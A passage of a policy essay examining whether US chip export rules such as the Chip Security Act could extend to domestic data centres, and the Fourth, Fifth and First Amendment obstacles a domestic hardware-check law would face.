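None of the export measures regulates how companies use chips within the United States. The August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), applies before a chip is "exported or reexported to a foreign country" or transferred within a foreign country. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas therefore needs no check under the bill, whatever its owner trains on it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, described the aim similarly, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

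Export rules could still put the feature into American data centres. Nvidia would probably prefer to maintain one version of its firmware, so chips in Texas might also support location checks. Their owners would not have to switch the feature on, and BIS would have no power under the Act to demand the results.

The federal government has tried to monitor domestic computing before, but it relied on companies' own reports instead of mechanisms in the chips. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report very large training runs and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a lasting rule would need an act of Congress.

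Congress can regulate a national market in chips and computing services under its power over interstate commerce. It would have to state clearly what an agency may do, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance. A statute would have to say which chips or data centres it covered, who would check them, what the checkers could see and what the penalties were. Kasanmascheff describes a draft FRONTIER Act that would set federal safety standards for powerful AI models, but his account mentions no hardware checks.

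A domestic rule would also meet constitutional objections that export controls mostly avoid. Nobody has a right to an export licence, so BIS can attach conditions to one. An American company needs no licence to run chips that it already owns. Courts have not ruled on a chip control of this kind, but three parts of the Constitution are likely to matter:

- **The Fourth Amendment** restricts searches, including searches of businesses. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A chip law would be safer if data centres could challenge a demand before complying. Location checks would also be easier to defend than records of customers' work, since a chip's address reveals little about anyone's private affairs.
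- **The Fifth Amendment** requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. An update that only reports costs its owner little. A rule that permanently slowed chips a company had already bought would give it a much better claim.
- **The First Amendment** may limit the government's power to make a company write software. Apple argued this in 2016, when the FBI wanted help to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Bernabei and colleagues note that the FBI got into the phone another way before the court heard the dispute, so the question remains open. The FBI was relying on a general law from 1789, and a modern statute written for chips would give the government a stronger position.

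A rule that collected less information would be easier to defend. Bernabei and colleagues would have chips report only a few facts, such as whether a training run had passed a set size. They also give copies of the model's weights as an example of suitably limited information, which seems a mistake because anyone who obtains the weights has the model. A hash, or short fingerprint, of each saved copy would let an inspector confirm later that the developer had not altered it, and the weights could stay in the developer's data centre.
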